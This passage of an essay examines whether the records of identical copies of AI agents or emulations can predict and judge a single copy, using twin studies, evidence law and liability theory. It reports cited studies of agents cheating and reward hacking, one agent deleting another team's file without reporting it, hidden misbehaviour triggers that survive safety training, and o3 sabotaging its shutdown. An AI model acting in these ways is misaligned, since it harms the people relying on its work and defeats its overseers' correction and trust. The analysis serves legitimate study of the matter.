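Identical twins are the closest human comparison. The German psychiatrist Johannes Lange reported in *Crime as Destiny* (1929) on 13 pairs of identical twins in which at least one twin had been to prison. Both had been to prison in ten of those pairs, but in only two of 17 non-identical pairs. Later studies had larger samples and found a smaller difference. In 1977 the Danish criminologist Karl Christiansen reported on male pairs in which at least one twin had a criminal record. Both twins had a record in 35 percent of the identical pairs and 13 percent of the non-identical pairs.

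A concordance of 35 percent means that, of every 100 such pairs, 35 contain two offenders and 65 contain one. That makes 135 offenders, 70 of whom have an offending twin, so an offender's identical twin has a 52 percent chance of having a record too. For non-identical twins, the same calculation gives 23 percent. The twin's record is informative, but nearly half the identical twins of offenders had no record, despite having the same genes and usually the same upbringing. Sibling copies start out much more alike than twins, because they also share every memory and habit up to the moment of copying, but no one knows how alike they would be after forty years apart.

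### Copies as a source of data

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy in which brain emulations do most of the work. He calls all the copies of one human a clan, though they may come from states stored at different ages. Clans could advise their members using statistics from similar copies, and a worker could see what a job would do to her by watching copies who had held it longer. But Hanson thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, which would make statistics from other teams less useful.

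While working on the book, Hanson asked his blog readers to imagine that someone made 100 exact copies of a close community of up to a few hundred people five years ago. In the post, *Help Me Imagine*, he suggests that a member might want to know how many copies of her marriage have survived and what the couples fought about. The communities might even coordinate their meals and films so that their records stay relevant to one another. But a copy who does exactly the same things would teach her nothing new, except perhaps that her actions are not random. The statistics could also do damage, because all the copies of a wife might start to worry if a few copies of her husband ran away.

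Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, focuses on finding trustworthy workers. Copies of a saved emulation initially share its motives and loyalties, so an employer could put some of them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software directly, and apply the results to their untested siblings. Shulman recognises that experience might change the copies' values. He suggests that members of a "superorganism", a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed. This would keep the test results relevant to the untested copies.

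*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively makes a similar point about AI systems in general, that copying AIs with non-indexical goals creates identically motivated agents and provides "large datasets to predict the behavior of those agents". A goal is non-indexical if it does not refer to the agent who has it. Wanting a bridge to be built is an example, whereas wanting to get rich oneself is not. This restriction seems to matter more for cooperation than for prediction. Copies that each want money for themselves may steal from one another, but a record of when they do still helps to predict what the next copy will do.

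The same data would help an attacker. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies to find a psychological weakness and then exploit it in the whole clan. They also observe that related AI instances could be more alike than distant stages of one human life. This is a reason to think other copies' records are relevant, since parole boards consider what a man of forty did at twenty, and a copy made this morning probably resembles the other copies more than he resembles his younger self.

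### Fifty clean episodes

Suppose a lineage misbehaves in 2 percent of episodes, where an episode is one task from start to finish. One of its copies has completed 50 episodes without misbehaving. If all copies had the same risk, more than a third of them would have a clean record by chance, and the estimate for this copy would stay at 2 percent. If copies differ in risk, the clean record is some evidence that this one has a below-average risk.

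One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to treat the lineage rate as if it came from a certain number of earlier episodes by this same copy. If that number is w, then:

estimate = (0.02 × w) / (w + 50)

The table shows the result for three values of w, and how much copies would have to differ for each value to be right.

| Episodes the lineage rate counts for (w) | Standard deviation of the copies' own rates | Estimate for this copy | Copies with 50 clean episodes |
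|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 37% |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 44% |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 0.3% | 69% |

The calculation assumes that the copies' rates of misbehavior follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for problems like this. When w is 10, a few bad copies cause most of the harm, and over two fifths of the copies misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, so fifty clean episodes are good evidence that a copy is not one of the bad ones. When w is 10,000, the copies are so alike that a copy's own record hardly matters.

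A lineage record of ten million episodes would establish very precisely that the average is 2 percent, but it would not determine w, because the average would be the same whether every copy misbehaved in one episode out of 50 or one copy in 50 misbehaved every time. Only repeated observation of the same individuals can settle which is true, as with Imrey and Dawid's two populations of offenders, but this is easy with copies. An observer could watch 1,000 of them for 50 episodes each and count the clean records. About 370 clean records would suggest that the copies are nearly identical, and about 690 that they differ a great deal.

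A bad record raises the estimate, again by less when w is larger. If a copy has misbehaved in five of its 50 episodes, the estimate is 8.7 percent when w is 10, 4.7 percent when w is 100, and only 2.04 percent when w is 10,000. But a copy with a true rate of 2 percent would misbehave exactly five times in 50 episodes only about once in 370 cases. A sensible observer would suspect that something about this copy had changed, such as its instructions, and would stop trusting the high value of w.

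The estimate also depends on which tasks the 50 episodes involved. Suppose that one episode in 20 involves an unsupervised payment, and copies steal in 40 percent of those and never otherwise. The lineage rate is again 2 percent. If a copy's 50 clean episodes were all translations, they are no evidence of how it handles money, and the best estimate of the chance that it steals at its next unsupervised payment is 40 percent.

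### What current models do

Models from different lineages behave very differently. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, told to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

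OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, nearly 80 times as often. Knowing which model an agent runs on therefore helps a great deal in predicting whether it will cheat. Knowing which company made the model helps much less, since Gray Swan gives rates of 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These rates are averages over the scenarios, so Neon would score 8.0 percent whether it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or cheated in 8 percent of the runs of every scenario.

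The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller differences in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article (茄子, 2026), reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

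To find out how much copies of the same model differ, one has to run that model repeatedly, because comparing different models does not show this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and asked each question six times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6 percent correctly on a single try, but its score fell to 80.5 percent when it had to get all four variants of a question right four times each. Across the models, about half of such shortfalls came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

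Each try began from the same stored state with the same question, so the variation between tries is due to chance, not a difference in disposition. One copy's failure rate on exactly that question is therefore the right estimate for the next copy. But even a slight change to the question can matter. Among the 12 best models, failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others (a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20). In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three variants 11 times in total. The study probably makes models look less consistent than they usually are, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had gotten wrong. It also measures correct answers, not honest conduct.

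Copies can be very consistent on ordinary programming tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each, over two sessions. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. The numbers of successes per task in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.92. For most of these tasks, other copies' results on the same task would predict one copy's result very well, and much better than the overall success rate of about 20 percent would.

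Experience can change an agent's conduct quickly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The effect carried over to new problems with no teammates' work in view. Among agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen no earlier work. If the models' weights did not change, this effect must come from what the agents retained of the earlier task, and a copy restarted without that information should not show it.

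A lineage record from solo work may therefore overstate how well a copy will behave in a team. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Teamwork might also lower standards without a bad example, for instance if each agent leaves the checking to the others.

A copy's behaviour also depends on its instructions, and the effect varies by model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but four models cheated more. So an observer has no general rule for inferring how a lineage will behave under one set of instructions from how it behaved under another.

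### Can an agent made of changeable parts have a reputation?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, conclude from such variability that language model agents cannot support a reputation. They describe reputation as a loop in which an agent acts, others judge its conduct and reward or punish it, and the record of those judgments influences who trusts it with work in future. The loop both informs people about the agent and disciplines the agent.

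They give eight conditions for the loop to work. The agent with the reputation has to persist over time, behave consistently enough for its past to predict its future, and deal with others repeatedly. Both it and the community have to remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its conduct, and a bad reputation must hurt it. A new identity must be hard to get, or cheats will start again under another name. Others also have to learn from seeing cheats punished. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each has one body that lasts, suffers and is hard to duplicate.

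Hu and colleagues argue that reputation suits AI agents poorly, for four reasons. An agent's operator can replace any of its parts, including its model, instructions, tools and memory store, without changing its name. Its personality is also easy to change. In one study they cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Its memory is detachable, so it may forget any punishment when its context resets. And anyone who controls the software can copy or delete the agent at almost no cost. They compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in whom different personalities may take control.

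These features make several kinds of fraud possible. An operator can build a good reputation with one model and then substitute a worse one, or abandon a bad reputation and start again. Someone can clone a trusted agent, modify the clone and benefit from the resemblance. An agent can also complete thousands of trivial transactions in a few hours to build a record that wins it one valuable contract, which it then abuses. Hu and colleagues conclude that such a score is worse than no score, because it makes people confident without good reason.

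They answer the objection that corporations have reputations but no bodies by pointing out that the people behind a corporation can lose money or go to prison. They agree that an operator can be held accountable today, but expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents and some end up with no owner. They argue that more stable personalities wouldn't solve the problem, because the stability belongs to a particular configuration, which the operator can still change. They accept that human identity is fluid too, but note that nobody can copy a person, reset her to last week or secretly replace her with someone else under the same name.

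This is a strong case against trusting a name, but a much weaker one against using the lineage record of unmodified copies, which have the same weights, instructions, tools and saved notes as the siblings on record. Two of the features that undermine reputation as a form of discipline even help with prediction. Easy copying produces more data, and an agent that cannot learn from its last thousand tasks will approach the next one as it approached the first. Similarly, a buyer can use the failure rate of a type of smoke alarm to judge how far to rely on one, even though reputation cannot motivate an alarm.

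One of Hu and colleagues' worries does apply to unmodified copies. In experiments they cite, models behaved well until a particular trigger appeared and then misbehaved, and safety training did not remove this tendency. If one unmodified copy has such a trigger, they all do. A million episodes of good behavior would then be no more reassuring than a thousand if the trigger appeared in none of them. A large sample of people usually includes some who react differently, but the copies may all share the same flaw.

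Hu and colleagues propose a remedy close to a lineage record. They want to use cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation and triggers a new evaluation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how fine-grained this should be. Counting every saved note as a change would soon leave each copy with only its own record, while counting only changes to the weights would give copies with opposite instructions the same record. This is the reference class problem again, although here an observer can test whether a note matters by running copies with and without it.

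In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld similarly argued that because the same software drives every car in a self-driving fleet, the law should treat the fleet as a single driver and judge its safety by its combined record. A manufacturer could meet its duty of care if tests before sale showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it warned buyers about the remaining risk. On this approach, one crash does not prove that the software is defective, just as one accident does not prove that someone is a bad driver.

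A fleet of self-driving cars is more like a single driver than a clan of emulations is, because the cars do not each learn their own habits and the manufacturer can send the same update to all of them. But after an update, the old record describes an earlier driver, and it may take many more miles to find out whether the new one is safer. The cars can also differ physically. If one has a damaged sensor, the fleet's excellent record is a poor guide to how safely that car will drive.

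## Which objections still hold when a copied mind is judged?

Suppose an operator uses copies from two lineages, A and B, to handle payments. A copies steal 8 percent of the unsupervised payments they receive, and B copies steal 0.5 percent. The operator's software sends an unsupervised payment to a random copy among those on duty, and the money disappears. The log that would show which copy received the payment is missing. These figures are invented, but a lineage record could supply similar ones.

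If ten copies of each lineage were on duty, the odds are 16 to 1 that the thief was an A, because A copies steal 16 times as often. But each of the ten A copies has only a 9 percent chance of being the thief. The lineage record cannot narrow this down, because all ten share it.

Now suppose one A and ten Bs were on duty. The A is 16 times as likely as any one B to be the thief, so the odds that the A did it are 16 to 10. That is a probability of 62 percent, which is above the civil threshold. The case resembles the blue bus, except that the probability comes partly from the accused copy's own disposition to steal.

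| Copies on duty | Chance that an A did it | Chance for each A | Chance for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten As, ten Bs | 94% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| One A, ten Bs | 62% | 62% | 3.8% |
| One A, one B | 94% | 94% | 5.9% |

The record could hardly support a criminal conviction. Even with one copy of each lineage, the probability is just below 0.95, the threshold in Shaviro's example. With ten Bs on duty, the A would have to steal 95 percent of the payments it received for the probability to reach that threshold.

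### Twins whom DNA could not separate

Courts have faced the problem of the ten A copies on a smaller scale, with identical twins. In Malaysia, the brothers Sathis and Sabarish Raj were both charged with trafficking cannabis and raw opium, and both faced hanging. Police had allegedly found the drugs in one twin's car in 2003, and his brother arrived soon afterwards. ABA Journal's *Identical Twin Escapes Gallows in Real-Life Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that, because of a police error, only the brothers knew which of them should be on trial.

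The Star's *Identical twins escape death penalty* (2009) reports that the judge had no doubt one of the twins was the culprit, but she acquitted both. Mail & Guardian's *Twins escape hangman over identity confusion* (2009) quotes her as saying, "I can't be sending the wrong person to the gallows." If nothing else separated them, each twin had a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is far too low for a conviction. But acquitting both rewarded silence, since both could go free as long as neither informed on the other.

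A French court faced a similar difficulty in early 2026, when identical twin brothers were among five people on trial over a double murder and several attempted murders in 2020. 1News' *Identical twins' DNA match complicates French murder case* (2026) reports that DNA on an assault rifle from a later gun battle came from one of the twins, but experts could not say which. Prosecutors also accused both of helping to plan the killings, a charge that does not depend on who held the rifle. The authorities turned to phones, surveillance and wiretaps to tell the brothers apart, according to Ynet's *Identical twins on trial for double murder in France*. Newer laboratory methods can sometimes help too, as Scientific American's *Identical twins on trial* explains.

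If a DNA profile fits one unrelated person in a billion, a match has a likelihood ratio of about a billion for a twin over a stranger, but only 1 for one twin over the other. Likewise, the lineage record favours an A over a B by 16 to 1 but cannot favour one A over another. Distinguishing siblings takes case-specific evidence, which for software is usually a log. Logs are inexpensive to keep, so a court could reasonably ask the operator why this one is missing.

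A civil court can instead hold two people liable when it cannot tell which one is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, mentions a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which twin was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. One man therefore had to pay for his brother's child, but otherwise the father could have avoided paying by keeping quiet.

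### Predicting an act and proving one

Philosophers and lawyers developed the main objections to naked statistical evidence with humans and companies in mind. The next table shows how well they apply to unmodified copies with an accurate lineage record. These judgements are extrapolations from the published arguments, not published findings. "Stands" means the objection is about as strong as it is against judging a human by a base rate, though it may not be very strong in either case.

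| Objection | Predicting what a copy will do | Proving what a copy did |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is insensitive | Fails | Stands |
| It shows only generic guilt | Fails | Weakens |
| The reference class is arbitrary | Weakens | Weakens |
| It gives no incentive to behave well | Weakens | Stands, unless siblings share goals |
| It spreads errors unfairly | Weakens | Stands |
| It denies autonomy | Weakens | Stands |

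The **sensitivity** objection holds against a verdict that an A copy stole a particular payment, but not against a forecast that it has an 8 percent chance of stealing. The forecast is a claim about the copy's disposition, and if the lineage had been more honest, its record would have been better and the forecast lower. But if a B copy had taken the payment, the A copy's record would be the same, and a court relying on that record would still find against the A copy.

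The payment case also shows that the distinction between generic and specific guilt cannot fully explain what is wrong with profile evidence. Di Bello and colleagues use this distinction to solve a puzzle. On one definition, evidence tracks the truth to some degree if its likelihood ratio is above 1. Profiles seem to pass this test, yet a defendant would fit the profile whether or not he was guilty. Their solution is that the ratio is above 1 only for the generic hypothesis that he commits crimes of this type. But when one A and ten Bs are on duty, learning that a copy is the A multiplies its odds of having stolen this specific payment by 16, and the evidence is still insensitive, because the copy would be the A whether or not it stole the payment.

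A replay could sometimes remove the problem. If chance plays no part in what the copies do, and someone saved each copy's state and inputs, an investigator could run the afternoon again and see which copy steals. An innocent copy would be honest in the replay too, so a verdict based on the replay would be sensitive. But current language models usually choose their words partly at random, so replaying them would give only another rate of theft.

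**Generic and specific guilt.** A general burglary rate may be wrong for a particular burglary. Di Bello and colleagues accept such a rate only if offenders have the profile about equally often in every context, or if the crime's context is typical. Investigators can rarely check either condition for human burglars. With copies, they can measure the rate in the crime's context directly by giving 1,000 fresh copies of each lineage the same payment under the same conditions. If the A copies steal 30 percent of these payments and the B copies steal 1 percent, the court can use a ratio of 30 instead of 16.

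Testing copies supplies the number that Di Bello and colleagues call unknown, but it does not tie the evidence to a particular time and place, as they require, because the test copies were never near the missing money. This objection does not apply to forecasts, which concern what the copy will do in a certain kind of situation.

**The reference class.** Unlike a human, a new copy has an obvious reference class, which is the other unmodified copies in the same situation. As the copy changes, it becomes less clear which changes matter. A forecaster can test which ones do on other copies, but a court may not be able to if the copy has since overwritten the notes it had on the day of the theft.

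Proof raises a further difficulty that forecasting avoids. When one A and one B are on duty, the A has a 94 percent chance of being the thief. If nine more Bs are on duty, this falls to 62 percent, although nothing about the A has changed. The forecast for the A's next payment is 8 percent whoever else is on duty. Di Bello and colleagues make a similar distinction when they refuse to count walking down a street full of drug dealers as a criminal profile.

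**Incentives.** If one A works with ten Bs and a court relies on the record, the A is in the same position as the Blue Bus Company. It is held liable for every theft, so it has a good reason not to steal, while the Bs, like the Red Bus Company, have no such reason. With ten copies of each lineage, no single copy's probability of guilt passes the threshold, so none of them is deterred.

Whether the court could penalise all ten As depends on what the As care about. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, this does not deter her. If the twins are devoted, so that each is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the problem is worse, because Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and leave her free to commit more. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should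 treat selfish twins as two agents and devoted twins as one, and punish both devoted twins for what either does.

Punishing both would also deter selfish twins, because the guilty one could never escape punishment. The objection is that the other twin is innocent and had no part in the plan. That objection is weaker when siblings pursue one shared goal. The incentive objection is weaker then too, because the lineage as a whole can avoid the penalty by stealing less.

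It is uncertain whether any current copies share goals in this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them, in an added sentence, that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies, but the added sentence may just have made the shutdown sound more drastic.

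Human twins can exploit their likeness even when their goals are not in doubt. French police said that the brothers on trial often swapped clothes, phones and documents, according to the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva. Copies that share a goal could swap accounts or erase logs much more easily.

Forecasts create a milder incentive problem. If an operator bars every A from handling payments, no single A can earn the job back. But the rule still prevents thefts, and it gives the developer a commercial reason to lower the 8 percent rate. For models whose weights do not change in use, the developer's incentive probably matters more than any single A's.

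**Fair shares of error.** In 1,000 thefts with one A and ten Bs on duty, the A commits about 615 but is held responsible for all 1,000, while the Bs are never held responsible for any of its thefts. Di Bello and O'Neil object to this inequality between innocent defendants. One could reply that the A's extra risk comes from its own disposition and not from other people's crimes, but the A did not choose its disposition, and in about 385 of these cases it did nothing wrong.

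The fairness objection is much weaker for forecasts. Detaining a whole group of humans can mean detaining many harmless people, as in Imrey and Dawid's second population. If new copies are identical, every A has the same 8 percent risk. None is harmless, so none bears a burden because of a danger that only others pose. The objection becomes stronger again as the copies diverge.

**Autonomy.** Wasserman objected that statistical verdicts ignore a person's capacity to diverge from his associates or his past. A forecast of 8 percent leaves room for that capacity, since it implies that the copy will probably be honest. It also rests on choices by minds that started with the same values and habits, which are better evidence of how this copy chooses than a neighbour's conduct would be. A verdict that the copy stole leaves no room for the capacity to diverge. Wasserman's objection covers inferences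 from a defendant's own past, so it applies however closely the siblings resemble the accused. The objection may be weak, as evidence of motive suggests, but copying does not make it weaker.

### When the record is one's own

The law restricts what even a person's own record can prove. Treating the lineage record as the copy's own would therefore not be enough to answer the remaining objections, even though the siblings' thefts reveal the copy's character about as well as its own thefts would.

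In American federal courts, *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (Federal Rules of Evidence, 2015) bars evidence of a person's character, or of their other crimes or acts, when its purpose is to show that they acted in character "on a particular occasion". A prosecutor may not argue that a man who has burgled three houses is a burglar by nature and so probably burgled the fourth. The court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving motive, opportunity, intent or identity.

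*The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* (Goode, 2024) describes a case in which two Miami police officers shot at a car and said that the driver had tried to run them over. The court let them present the driver's latest felony conviction as evidence that he had a motive to flee, because he had a probation hearing the next day and being caught with his passengers could have counted against him. The jury was not supposed to infer from the conviction that he was the sort of man who would drive at police officers.

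The rule can exclude evidence that most people would want to hear. In another of Goode's cases, the buyer of a smoothie franchise claimed that the company's agent had exaggerated the likely sales. Two other buyers were ready to testify that the same agent had made similar claims to them, but the appeals court held their testimony inadmissible. It described the agent's conduct in nearly the same situation, which is about as close as evidence about a human comes to a record of exact copies.

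The drafters did not claim that such evidence is worthless. In their notes, they concede that the basis of the rule "lies more in history and experience than in logic". They quote *Michelson v. United States*, a 1948 decision in which the Supreme Court said that courts exclude character evidence "despite its admitted probative value" because it tends to cause confusion, unfair surprise and prejudice. They also quote a California commission, which feared that jurors would reward good people and punish bad ones regardless of what had happened.

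Goode thinks these reasons mostly concern criminal defendants. He would abolish the rule in civil cases and let judges weigh the value of each piece of evidence against its dangers. He adds that courts already often admit character evidence by giving it one of the permitted labels.

Rule 404 refers to persons, so it may not protect a copy that the law regards as software. If it did apply, it would exclude the argument that the A probably stole the payment because As tend to steal. Whether the court saw the siblings' thefts as the copy's own acts or only as evidence of its character would make little difference. If A copies had an unusual way of hiding thefts, a court might admit evidence of that method to prove identity, but like the twins' DNA, it would identify only the lineage.

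Some of the reasons for the rule are weaker for copies. A judge who knows that the odds are 16 to 10 is less likely to give the record too much weight than a juror who hears that the defendant is a known thief. The California commission's worry still applies, because when a B took the money, a verdict against the A would punish it for what it is like and not for anything it did.

The rule also treats the two sides differently. A criminal defendant may present evidence of good character, and the prosecutor may present evidence of bad character only in reply. According to the notes, the defendant needs this as a counterweight to the government's resources. By analogy, a B copy could point to its lineage's honesty. The next rule, however, normally requires a party to prove character through reputation or someone's opinion, so the B copy could probably call an expert on its lineage but not present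 a list of 10,000 honest payments.

Courts can still use a record in forecasts. Di Bello and colleagues note that judges deciding on release before trial may consider criminal history, age and employment. American law thus already makes much the same distinction as the table of objections, allowing a person's own record as evidence of what he will do but restricting it as evidence of what he did.

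### Who should answer for what a copy did?

So far the problem has been to find the guilty copy. Suppose someone finds the log, and it shows that the third A took the money. Should the other copies face any consequences?

Corbin (2001) raised this question on an internet mailing list. He listed four traditional reasons for punishment: deterrence, removal, retribution and rehabilitation. He thought only deterrence and removal were both logical and feasible at present. If a crime came from "lower level" impulses, he would punish only the duplicate who committed it. If it came directly from beliefs or ideology, he thought society should consider punishing all the close duplicates.

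Copying duplicates impulses as well as beliefs, so likeness alone cannot justify this distinction. Perhaps Corbin thought that an impulse depends more on the moment, while a shared ideology will lead the other duplicates to the same crime. That would be a reason to remove them, since removal rests on a forecast. If copies are nearly identical, a theft by the third A is almost as much evidence about the other nine as about the thief, and an operator who takes the thief off payments should probably take them all off. Retribution is different because it responds to an act, which the other nine did not commit.

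The economist Robin Hanson answered the next day in *Re: Forks, Duplicates, and Justice* (Hanson, 2001). He asks whether the original could have foreseen and prevented the crime before the split. If the split happened too long ago for that, he writes that the other duplicates should clearly not be punished. If the original could have prevented the crime, he considers the question open, but thinks the case for punishing a duplicate is stronger when that duplicate is easier to find and punish.

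Hanson's test makes sense for deterrence, since a person who expects her copies to be punished for one another's crimes will be careful about copying herself. It applies less well to copies that an operator makes without asking them, because then it is the operator, or the developer who knew about the 8 percent, who could have foreseen the theft.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more general basis for shared responsibility. Just as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago, related AI instances may have some collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. The comparison works best for acts before the copying, which every copy remembers and which came from the state they all inherited. It works less well for another copy's later acts, because a person could have prevented her own earlier acts, while the first A had no control over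 what the third A did with the payment.

Even for acts committed before the copying, it is unclear how much punishment each copy deserves. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a murderer whose two brain hemispheres end up in separate bodies, creating two people who each continue his life. If only one had survived, that person would deserve the murderer's full punishment. Someone else's existence doesn't seem to change what a person deserves, so when both survive, each should deserve the full punishment. But then the total punishment deserved has doubled just because he divided.

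If a thief's stored state becomes ten copies, the same argument implies that all ten deserve full punishment for one theft. One could reply that none of the ten is the original thief and that nobody can deserve punishment for another person's act. But then a thief could escape punishment by copying itself. Compensation doesn't raise this problem, since the victim lost one payment and is owed only that amount, whichever copies provide it.

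Backups raise the question in another form. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who makes a backup in March and dies in a parachuting accident months later. A new Shriya starts from the backup in August and remembers nothing after March. Should she go to prison for a crime the first Shriya committed in July? She could argue that if someone had started the backup in a second body in March, nobody would blame that second Shriya for the crime, and that she differs from that Shriya only in having started later.

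The argument seems strong, but Schwitzgebel's other examples suggest that it would also deprive the new Shriya of a Nobel Prize for work done after March and free her from promises made in July. It might even let a criminal escape by making a backup, committing the crime and destroying herself. Hanson's test helps with this last case, because if she was already planning the crime in March, the restored Shriya inherits the plan and a court could hold her responsible for it, though the backup contains no guilty intention if the idea first occurred to her in July.

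The arguments from Hanson and Schwitzgebel suggest that a copy can make a modest claim based on its choices since copying. Nobody should blame it for another copy's later act that it neither planned nor could have prevented, and by the same reasoning it deserves credit for its own honest work. This does not entitle it to a better forecast, since its own clean record hardly matters if copies are nearly identical. But a copy that says experience has changed it can ask someone to duplicate its present state and watch what the duplicates do, a test no human could have.

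Arbel and colleagues would avoid much of the problem by making a legal entity liable instead of any copy. Their proposed "algorithmic corporation" would have a human owner but AI managers, and could own property and be sued. Every act on its behalf would carry a secure digital certificate linking it to the entity. If one of its copies stole, the entity would pay from its own assets, and nobody would have to find out which copy did it, just as a company can be liable for an act by an unidentified employee.

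They expect the managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because other AIs might waste or steal resources the managers need. Entities that chose badly would run out of money, and over time each entity would act more like a single agent that the law can deter. This deterrence depends on the AIs caring about the entity's future, and a copy that exists only for one short task may not care. Under this arrangement, the lineage is also the wrong group to hold liable. If ten A copies work for ten different entities, only the entity whose certificate was used should pay, although the other nine may want to check their own A copies.

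### One wrong estimate, ten thousand copies

When one test result is applied to every copy of a mind, the copies are all judged correctly or all judged wrongly. Suppose a company bars workers from handling payments if they fail an honesty test, and the test wrongly fails one honest worker in ten. If the company tests 10,000 honest people separately, it wrongly bars about 1,000 of them. If it tests one copy of an honest mind and applies the result to all 10,000 copies, the expected number of errors is the same, but there is a 90 percent chance that it bars none of them and a 10 percent chance that it bars them all.

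Passing a dishonest lineage is probably more dangerous than rejecting an honest one, because the dishonest lineage gains access to 10,000 accounts at once. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that when many targets share a weakness, rare but very destructive cyberattacks could cause much of the expected damage.

Copying also makes the error cheaper to avoid, because a second test of the lineage covers all 10,000 copies and the company can spend more on making it thorough. If the two tests' errors are independent and the company bars only lineages that fail both, the chance of wrongly barring an honest one falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Repeating the same test would not achieve this if the test is flawed, for instance if it counts an unusual but honest way of recording payments as theft. If one copy shows that the estimate is wrong, the company should correct it for every sibling, including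 those that never complained.

Verdicts based on the record can make the record less accurate. Suppose 11,000 payments go at random to one A and ten Bs. The A receives about 1,000 and steals 80, while the Bs together receive about 10,000 and steal 50. If a court blames the A for all 130 thefts and the verdicts enter the record, lineage A appears to steal 13 percent of its payments and lineage B none. Every A copy elsewhere now looks worse than it is, and the next court will be certain that the A did it. Dividing each theft between the lineages in proportion to the odds would prevent this, but it would only reproduce the original estimates. Those estimates can improve only if the record includes thefts traced to a particular copy through a log or other case-specific evidence.
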